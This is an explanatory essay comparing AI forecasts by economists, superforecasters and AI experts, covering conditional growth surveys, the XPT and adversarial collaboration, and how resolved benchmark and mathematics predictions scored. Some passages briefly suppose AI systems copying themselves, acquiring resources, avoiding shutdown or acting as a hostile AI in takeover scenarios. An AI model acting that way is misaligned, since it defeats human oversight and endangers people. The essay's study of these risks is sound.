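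**Present methods are enough.** In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2025, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Like LEAP's vote shares, this figure is a share of respondents, not a probability. The question also did not cover whether new methods might produce AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believed that something fundamental was missing, but still gave a 60 percent chance that people would find it in time for AGI by 2043.

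A researcher might give a 15 percent chance that present methods are enough for AGI. If they are, she expects AGI by 2036 with 60 percent probability, and if they aren't, with 5 percent. Her overall forecast is 0.15 × 60 + 0.85 × 5, or about 13 percent, even though she would have answered "unlikely" with the majority. To get below 1 percent while keeping the 60 percent, she would have to put the chance that present methods are enough below 1.7 percent, even if she gave new methods no chance of producing AGI by 2036. What counts as a "current approach" also changes. Training language models by large-scale trial and error was only beginning to spread when the society published its survey, and a researcher asked today might count it as one.

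**AI can speed up AI research.** Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that this would bring transformative AGI much sooner. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, and computers help engineers design better computers, but neither caused an explosion in growth. They added that a shortage of money limits research more than a shortage of intelligent people, since few of the world's millions of clever people work on AI. Building chip factories and running real-world experiments would also take time, however intelligent the managers were.

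These are good reasons to doubt that AI would speed up everything at once, but they are less convincing about AI research itself. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that AI able to accelerate research dramatically would have to be superhuman or cheaper than people, and so would already be transformative. But a system could be very good at AI research and cheap to run, yet unable to do most other jobs. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic concerns systems of this kind, though it covers only one company.

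The premise matters because it could affect many steps at once. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10 percent chance that AI speeds up research so much that each of the five technical steps becomes 90 percent likely, and otherwise accepts the ten-step table. The total then rises from 0.4 to 2.6 percent.

**Capable AI spreads quickly through the economy.** Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from their slow adoption by people and organisations, and they expect the economic effects to take decades. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make a similar point with an example from the history of electricity. Factory owners at first only replaced steam engines with electric motors, and gained much more only after redesigning their factories.

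AI could be adopted faster than electric motors were, because sufficiently capable AI might help to redesign the factory, which motors couldn't do. But safety rules, customers' habits and the need to build physical equipment would still slow adoption. Slow adoption is a reason to lower the probability that AI transforms society by 2036, but not the probability that AI able to do most jobs exists by then.

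### Doubt about AI and doubt about its effects

People may forecast little economic change because they doubt that AI will improve or because they doubt that better AI would change the economy much. Karger and colleagues separated these two doubts by asking conditional questions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The paid participants spent about eight hours on the survey on average.

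Participants first forecast the American economy, taking everything into account. They then forecast it again under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and estimated how likely each scenario was. In the rapid scenario, AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them today, though businesses may not yet have adopted it. The economists gave slow progress 39 percent on average, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. The superforecasters gave rapid progress 13 percent.

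The median forecasts of annual economic growth were:

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The typical economist therefore expects that, even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, growth in the late 2040s will be somewhat below the average of the post-war boom. No group's median comes near the 30 percent a year that some writers on transformative AI have discussed. The economists' most common reason was that technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. They did expect large changes for workers, forecasting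 that under rapid progress the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050.

Karger and colleagues then divided the total variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into its sources. About 84 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1 percent from disagreement about growth under the same scenario, and 0.3 percent from disagreement about how likely the scenarios were. The researchers concluded that economists disagree mainly about the effects of AI. This contradicts the economist Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that the main disagreement was about AI progress.

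The economists disagreed widely about AI progress, even though the 0.3 percent might suggest otherwise. A quarter of them gave slow progress a probability of 17 percent or less, and a quarter gave it 60 percent or more. Their disagreement hardly affects the growth forecasts because most of them think the speed of progress makes little difference to growth. Two economists who give rapid progress probabilities of 10 and 20 percent will differ by only 0.1 percentage points in their overall growth forecasts if both expect it to add one point to growth, but by 2.5 points if both expect it to add 25. The same spread of opinion about AI progress could therefore greatly affect the forecasts of a group that expected explosive growth from advanced AI.

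The study has other limits. Each scenario combined several abilities, so two people who assumed "rapid" progress might have pictured different machines, and some of their apparent disagreement about economics may be about AI. No scenario covered progress faster than "rapid". The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards past growth rates. But LEAP's results support the main finding. In February 2026, LEAP's panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than these participants had, yet its economic forecasts were much the same.

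Conditional questions also show where a small probability comes from. For the rapid scenario, the economists' combined forecasts give a 10 percent chance that growth will exceed 8.4 percent a year in the late 2040s. Multiplying this by the 14 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030 gives a 1.4 percent chance of both. Someone who thinks that is too low can say whether she disputes the 14 percent or the 10 percent. The 1.4 percent excludes any chance that AI reaches the same level after 2030 and then causes such growth.

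### Extraordinary claims

People who give transformative AI a very low probability sometimes say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This is a sensible rule for updating a probability that one already has. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone sees evidence that is ten times as likely if transformative AI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. If she started with a probability of 0.1 percent, she should raise it to 1 percent. If she started at 5 percent, she should raise it to 34 percent, and if she started at 10 percent, to 53 percent. The lower her starting probability, the more evidence she needs to reach a given level.

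People disagree about the starting probability, and the maxim doesn't supply one. Davidson's method gave a probability of AGI in the next 20 years anywhere from below 1 percent to 14 percent, depending on how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried to build it. Whether a claim is extraordinary also depends on the reference class. Economic growth of 30 percent a year looks extraordinary after two centuries of growth at a few percent, but the past decade of AI research makes another large improvement in AI look ordinary.

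Confident low forecasts can sound extraordinary too, since they require ruling out nearly every route to transformative AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite a 1920 *New York Times* editorial that dismissed space travel because a rocket would have nothing to push against in a vacuum. They add that experts were just as wrong when they predicted flying cars and moon bases. The economists' forecast that growth would be only 3.5 percent a year in the rapid scenario has no precedent either, since no economy has ever had machines that outperform people at most tasks.

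Two people who start at 0.1 and 5 percent can both follow the maxim and still disagree for a long time. To reach 90 percent, the person starting at 5 percent needs evidence that is about 170 times as probable if transformative AI is coming as if it isn't, while the person starting at 0.1 percent needs evidence that is about 9,000 times as probable.

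## Why have superforecasters and AI experts disagreed, and did debate bring them together?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion could narrow such disagreements. It brought superforecasters and experts together for four months and offered them money to persuade each other, but neither group changed its views much.

### What the two groups predicted in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The questions about AI risk were answered by 88 superforecasters, so some summaries that give 80 superforecasters and 89 experts have the numbers reversed. About 30 of the experts who answered those questions specialised in AI.

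Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. They also gave prizes for written explanations that helped others forecast better.

No official body certifies AGI, so the organisers asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it exists. The median probabilities were:

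| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The large gap between 1 and 9 percent depends on one person's answer, because only five AI experts answered this question and 9 percent was their median. The median among all the experts who answered, between 12 and 15 people, was 3 percent. Nobody can score these forecasts until 2030.

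The organisers also asked when an "advanced AI" would pass a set of tests, including a Turing test, in which it must be mistaken for a human in conversation. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2045, according to Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the 33 superforecasters who answered gave such an AI a 25 percent chance by 2048.

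The superforecasters as a group thought an AI would probably pass the tests by 2060 but would probably not transform the world by 2070. In a survey after the tournament, their median forecast was a 3.75 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070. Their median forecast for AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or cause an equally profound change, was 13 percent.

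The two groups were furthest apart on danger. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Different views about when AI will arrive explain only part of the disagreement. The survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it. If the two groups had disagreed only about timing, the assumption should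 have removed most of the gap.

Superforecasters and experts nevertheless both thought AI risk deserved more attention. When the organisers asked them how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Four months of discussion

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if participants had been carefully weighing weak clues about the distant future, but less so if they mostly looked for evidence that they were right, which is easier when nobody will check the answer for decades. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-run forecasts but not especially extreme short-run ones. These participants also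 overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The format didn't help either. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions instead of concentrating on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Other participants, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, described teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waits of more than a week for a reply. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics and lost motivation as the work piled up.

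A smaller and more intensive debate might therefore have worked better, and the institute tried one the following spring.

### Looking for cruxes

In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to take part in an adversarial collaboration, which it described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 members of the "concerned" group were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many have long treated AI risk as a priority.

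Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Their question was the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover for at least a million years. The medians moved as follows:

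| Group | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the fall from 25 to 20 percent had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The participants' main task was to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. They proposed events, estimated how likely each one was, and said how likely they would consider catastrophe if the event happened and if it didn't. A good crux was an event they expected to change their forecasts a lot.

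The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of what a fairly strong crux would look like. A concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance of some reassuring event by 2030. If it happens, her forecast will fall to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, her forecast will rise to 29.7 percent. These numbers have to average out to her present forecast:

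0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A consistent forecaster can therefore expect to change her mind without knowing in which direction. Two people should expect a crux to bring their forecasts closer only if they disagree about how likely the event in question is or what it would mean.

One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1 percent chance, but said that if it happened, their forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. By the same averaging, if it didn't happen, their forecast would drop only to about 0.09 percent. The concerned participants would become less worried if years passed without such a finding. The institute expected this crux to reduce the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage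 points, or about 5 percent.

That result is disappointing but not very surprising. As the institute points out, if one question about the next few years could settle most of the dispute, the two sides would probably disagree less already. Several cruxes together might close more of the gap, but nobody knows how much more, because the answers are related and participants estimated the effect of each one separately.

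The two groups also had different cruxes. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers could make AI systems reliably do what people intend, though a war between major powers also ranked highly. The sceptics' best cruxes were whether anyone would develop new lethal technologies and whether AI systems would be seen harming people in pursuit of power. Progress in many AI abilities and AI's effect on the economy are often debated, but they were not strong cruxes for either group.

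### What the rest of the disagreement was about

Both groups expected AI to surpass people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90 percent probability and the concerned participants 88 percent. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

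The institute traced most of the remaining disagreement to four questions:

- How long will it take for AI to become far more capable than people at everything relevant?
- How often will AI systems develop goals that could lead to human extinction?
- Would killing everyone still be difficult for a very advanced AI?
- How well will society respond to the danger?

Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. The agreement is partly due to the broader list of outcomes, so it doesn't show that the sceptics simply expected the same catastrophe later. Still, it makes it hard to say that they think AI is safe. Several of them considered even their own low numbers worryingly high, and one wrote that a 1 percent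 risk was a high risk.

### Who becomes an expert on AI risk?

One explanation for the gap is that people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers. About 42 percent of the XPT's experts and 9 percent of its superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. More than half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in catastrophes. Selection was even stronger in the adversarial collaboration, because the institute chose people for their opposing views.

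Selection probably explains part of the gap, but people who work on AI risk aren't the only ones worried. Müller and Bostrom's survey also found worry among the most-cited AI authors. Selection also doesn't show which group is right, because people who understand the arguments for AI risk will tend to enter the field whether those arguments are good or bad but persuasive.

Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years, a period in which most things don't change drastically. Not all good forecasters share their view of AI. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that the forecasting team Samotsvety and the platform Metaculus, which had both done very well in Alexander's annual contests, gave higher risks from AI than the typical superforecaster. Thirteen Samotsvety forecasters had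 put the chance of AI taking over against human wishes by 2100 at 25 percent, assuming no other catastrophe came first.

### Base rates and knowledge of AI

Alexander noticed that the two groups in the XPT mostly agreed when they had clear data about the past, as with global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency, but disagreed about things that had never happened. This fits the idea that superforecasters rely heavily on base rates. The sceptics in the collaboration tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and some XPT participants recalled that the internet had affected economic growth less than people had predicted.

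But the concerned group also drew on history. Many large mammals died out on most continents when humans arrived, so the arrival of something more intelligent than humans looked dangerous to this group from the start. The two groups were using different reference classes, and counting cases more carefully would not have shown which was better. The sceptics also trusted theory less. They put little weight on arguments with many steps, and wanted evidence of an AI system actually doing something dangerous.

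One possible explanation for the disagreement is that the superforecasters knew too little about AI. McCluskey thought many of them dismissed recent progress as hype and hadn't looked at it closely. One doubted that AI could ever understand cause and effect, but became less sure after McCluskey showed him existing work on the problem. But none of the experts McCluskey met seemed to him to have substantial expertise in machine learning either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the questions that have resolved, although superforecasters underestimated AI progress more.

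Better knowledge might have narrowed the gap in the XPT. Lack of knowledge is a less convincing explanation for the disagreement in the collaboration, where the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director said he had seen no evidence that 1,000 hours would have led them to agree.

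### Can society cope?

There is more evidence for the explanation that people differ in how they think the world absorbs change. In the XPT, participants who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for nuclear and biological weapons. A general belief that civilisation is fragile, or that governments respond badly to danger, explains this pattern more easily than specialist knowledge of AI does.

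The written arguments support the same conclusion. Sceptical XPT teams argued that people would defend themselves, that regulators would step in, and that an AI would have little reason to spend resources hunting down millions of people in remote places. More worried teams replied that companies would hand important systems to AI because it ran them more efficiently, and that a hostile AI might need to succeed only once. Even complete knowledge of how AI systems work might not settle which of these accounts of human institutions is right.

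Peers' opinions may partly shape these beliefs. Both groups in the collaboration said that one of the most informative things they could learn by 2030 was whether their peers had changed their minds. They may simply be deferring to their peers, but the institute thinks it more likely that they would take a change of mind among trusted colleagues as a sign of important new information.

### Effort when nobody will know the answer

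Carelessness about questions that nobody will score is a poor explanation for the whole gap. It has some support from the XPT, where people had too many questions and little time for each. But participants in the collaboration worked much harder on a single subject and ended up almost as far apart. The account that Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues prefer fits this result better, because people can work very hard at defending what they already believe, and more work can't settle what will happen by 2100.

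Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' forecasts, was supposed to replace the feedback that forecasters can't yet get on long-range questions. In the XPT, the people who scored best on this measure gave lower risks. The top fifth of AI experts gave a median of 0.24 percent for extinction by 2100, against 3 percent for AI experts as a whole. If people who are better at predicting other forecasters are also more accurate about the distant future, this favours the lower estimates.

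There are good reasons not to rely on it. The top fifth of AI experts consisted of five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They may just know each other's opinions, since Hadshar notes that they are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

### Nearly the same dates by 2026

In the spring of 2026, experts and superforecasters on the institute's LEAP panel gave almost the same dates for AGI. Their answers implied about a 40 percent chance by 2050 for the experts and by 2047 for the superforecasters.

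In the XPT, the median probability that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 had been 20.5 percent among superforecasters and about 46 percent among experts, so most of the change seems to have come from the superforecasters. This comparison is rough because LEAP used a different test and a broader mix of experts, which may account for some of the convergence.

Discussion probably contributed little to this change. When the institute went back to a few XPT forecasters in May 2023, most of them had not changed their minds, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out since the tournament. Three more years of AI progress are a more likely cause.

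The two groups also agree that AI will probably do serious damage. In a LEAP survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 percent, that by 2050 an event caused by AI would kill at least 50 people or cost at least $100 billion. But such an event could be a single industrial accident or a large cyberattack. The XPT's definition of a catastrophe requires more than 800 million deaths at today's population, so people can easily agree about the smaller event and still disagree about catastrophe.

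The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* puts the experts' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe of that size before 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Some experts expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything worse happened. Superforecasters who now agree with the experts on dates may still disagree with them about the danger. In the 2023 collaboration, both sides gave powerful AI about a 90 percent chance by 2100, but the concerned group's final forecast of catastrophe was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

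Experts and superforecasters can agree on the dates and still be wrong, because they read the same news about the same AI systems and can easily make the same mistake. In 2022, both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve.

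## What happened to the small probabilities that have come due?

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. Participants had answered them in 2022, so it was now possible to check how much probability each group had given to what happened. Four of the questions were about AI tests:

- MATH is a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. The AI system has to work out and write the answer itself.
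- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, including law, medicine and history.
- QuALITY tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about texts several thousand words long.
- The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading annual contest for secondary-school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

AI did better on all four than either group had thought likely. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these probabilities for the results that occurred:

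| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The ratios in the last column show how strongly each result favours the experts' number over the superforecasters'. If the four questions were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. Someone who had trusted both groups equally in 2022 should then be more than 98 percent sure that the experts' numbers were better.

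But the four questions were not independent. Anyone who learned in 2022 that language models were about to improve unusually fast would have raised all four forecasts. If the questions had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied only a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results happening, and few of them would have agreed with that.

At the other extreme, AI would win Olympiad gold only in futures where it also did this well on the other three tests. The chance of all four results would then equal the chance of gold, which was 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the experts, and the ratio would be 3.7. With an average correlation of 0.5, four questions carry as much information as 1.6 independent ones, so the rough correction for correlated questions gives a ratio in between, about 5.

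Faster progress in language models is probably the main reason for all four results, so the strength of the evidence is much closer to a single ratio of between 2 and 4 than to 65. At 3 to 1, the onlooker should be 75 percent sure that the experts' numbers were better. But the results surprised the experts too, who had given each one less than an even chance.

### Too little progress in AI, too much in climate technology

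The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Perhaps AI experts understood something about AI that superforecasters missed. It is also possible that specialists of all kinds expect a lot from the technology they know best, and that AI happened to be the field where high expectations proved more accurate.

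The two groups were almost equally accurate on the resolved questions. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute explains that such rules do well when many questions are about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, as they were here. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than continuing the trend.

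The institute also wanted to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust, so it compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. A weak correlation would be hard to detect with so few questions, but so far the short-range results of the XPT give no reason to prefer either high or low estimates of the danger from AI.

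### Jacob Steinhardt's contest

Forecasters had already underestimated progress on MATH. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four tests for each June from 2022 to 2025. The best system at the time solved about 7 percent of the MATH problems, and the forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022. The actual best score was 50.3 percent, achieved by Google's Minerva model.

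AI also beat the forecast for MMLU, scoring 67.5 percent when forecasters had expected 57.1. Both results fell outside the range that forecasters had given a 90 percent chance. The results on the two computer vision tests were less surprising. AI did slightly better than expected at recognising actions in videos, and slightly worse at classifying images altered to fool it.

Low pay might explain some of this, since the prizes averaged about $20 per person per question. But Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting team Samotsvety around $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026. Its members gave only about a one-in-four chance that AI would score higher in 2026 than it actually did in 2022.

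In July 2022, less than three weeks after the first deadline, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, which were much better. He slightly overestimated progress on MATH, where the best score was 69.6 percent, and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. His *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) ranks the Metaculus community and Steinhardt himself first, then the XPT's AI experts, then its superforecasters, with Hypermind last. He was judging his own work on only two results. The XPT hadn't asked about 2023, so he had to compare its forecasts for 2024 with later Metaculus forecasts instead of outcomes.

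In the XPT's opening round, the superforecasters gave about a 5 percent chance that AI would score above 55 percent on the MATH benchmark in 2024. AI passed that level a year early. Some of them may not have had time to take Minerva into account, and their later forecasts were higher.

### The milestones of 2016

AI Impacts' surveys contain a longer list of predictions, and the organisers chose them years before anyone knew which would look surprising. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 survey, in which researchers estimated when AI would be able to reach 32 milestones. The median estimate was about 6 years for folding laundry as well as a shop assistant, 10 for writing a good high-school history essay, 34 for matching the best entrants in the Putnam (a university mathematics contest), and 43 for routinely proving new theorems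 worthy of a top journal.

Patrick Levermore (2023), then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked all 32 in February 2023. He took the probabilities that the researchers had given for five and a half years after the survey, and allowed laboratories another year to build and announce each system. Counting up the entries in his list gives these results:

| Probability the researchers gave | Number of milestones | Number reached |
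|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The researchers had expected AI to reach about nine milestones, and it reached ten. Their Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better). Levermore found that it would have risen to about 0.27 if they had made every predicted wait one and a half times as long, or 0.29 if they had shortened every wait by the same factor. So they did not generally expect AI progress too late or too early. Progress was faster than they expected in writing and programming, and slower in games and robotics, where machines still could not do laundry, for example.

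A score of 0.21 is respectable but not impressive, since giving every milestone a 31 percent chance, the share actually reached, would have produced the same score. Levermore admits that his method rounds probabilities down, which is unfair to the researchers, and that some of his verdicts are debatable. For example, he counted the high-school essay milestone as not yet reached three months after ChatGPT's release.

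The survey's combined forecast also gave human-level AI itself (HLMI) a 10 percent chance within nine years. That deadline passed in 2025 without HLMI. A sceptic who had said 1 percent would have done slightly better than the researchers, but the outcome was only 1.1 times as likely under the sceptic's forecast as under theirs. The same is true of the most-cited authors surveyed by Müller and Bostrom, who gave a 10 percent chance by 2024.

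### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Researchers' forecasts were furthest off on original mathematics. In the 2023 survey, they expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Benjamin Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the median answer in the December 2024 survey was about 2054. Todd co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and is a member of the LEAP panel.

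On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI system had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, as the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* The problem asks whether the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases can break down in three dimensions. In late October the proof still had no formal validation, which Todd says could take several years, so it is too early to score any forecast as though AI had definitely solved a Millennium problem.

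The survey gave a Millennium problem only as an example, so its milestone may not depend on that proof. In May 2026, mathematicians published comments on an AI system's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, an old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. One of them writes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that if a human had submitted the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". He adds that no earlier proof by AI had come close to that standard.

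It is harder to say whether AI has reached the 2016 milestone about publishable theorems, another small probability that has just come due. The median respondent gave it a 10 percent chance by 2026. The milestone requires AI to prove such theorems routinely and to think of them itself, whereas mathematicians had posed the unit distance conjecture decades earlier. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar difficulty. Its author predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, decided during the summer that this had clearly been wrong, and then found the case more ambiguous on a closer look.

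People who made forecasts after 2024 did somewhat better, but most still expected a longer wait. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially in solving one, by 2040. AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* puts the figure for 2030 at 20 percent. Todd gave 7 percent by December 2027. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds up, it will be one of the clearest cases of something happening that a forecaster had given a small probability. Todd already calls his forecast "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

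### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

AI has also moved faster than LEAP's panel expected on several tests, though some of the gaps are smaller than they look.

**FrontierMath** is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, he forecast a best score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI reached about 40 percent by the end of 2025, and Todd gives 94 percent for September 2026.

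In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 14 percent of the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that this meant 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved 3 of the 15 between them. A model that solves 14 percent of such problems on average would solve at least 5 out of 15 about one time in 20. Todd gives a higher score, 53 percent by the end of 2025, so he may be using a different set of problems.

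METR's time horizon is the length of the longest software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that AI can complete with an 80 percent success rate. In the spring of 2026, the panel's median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. That was just short of both medians, with more than seven months left in the year.

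Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. Todd, citing data from the research group Epoch AI, says the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd scores his own forecasts along with everyone else's. He had publicly argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, which gives him a reason to emphasise how slow others expected progress to be. But he admits that he also expected progress to be slower than it was. He says that three of his five formal LEAP forecasts are within his stated ranges and two were much too low.

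He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly scores rise once they leave the bottom of the scale. If ability improves at a steady rate, going from 2 to 4 percent may take about as long as going from 10 to 20 percent.

These errors were avoidable, as an earlier survey shows. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for that year from 421 people, mostly its own readers. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than most AI researchers do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives their median forecasts and the results:

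| Measure | Near the start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
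| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

They were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and RE-Bench and too optimistic about SWE-bench. OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24 percent around the time of the survey, which made that forecast easier. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was still higher than the score Todd expected for a year later.

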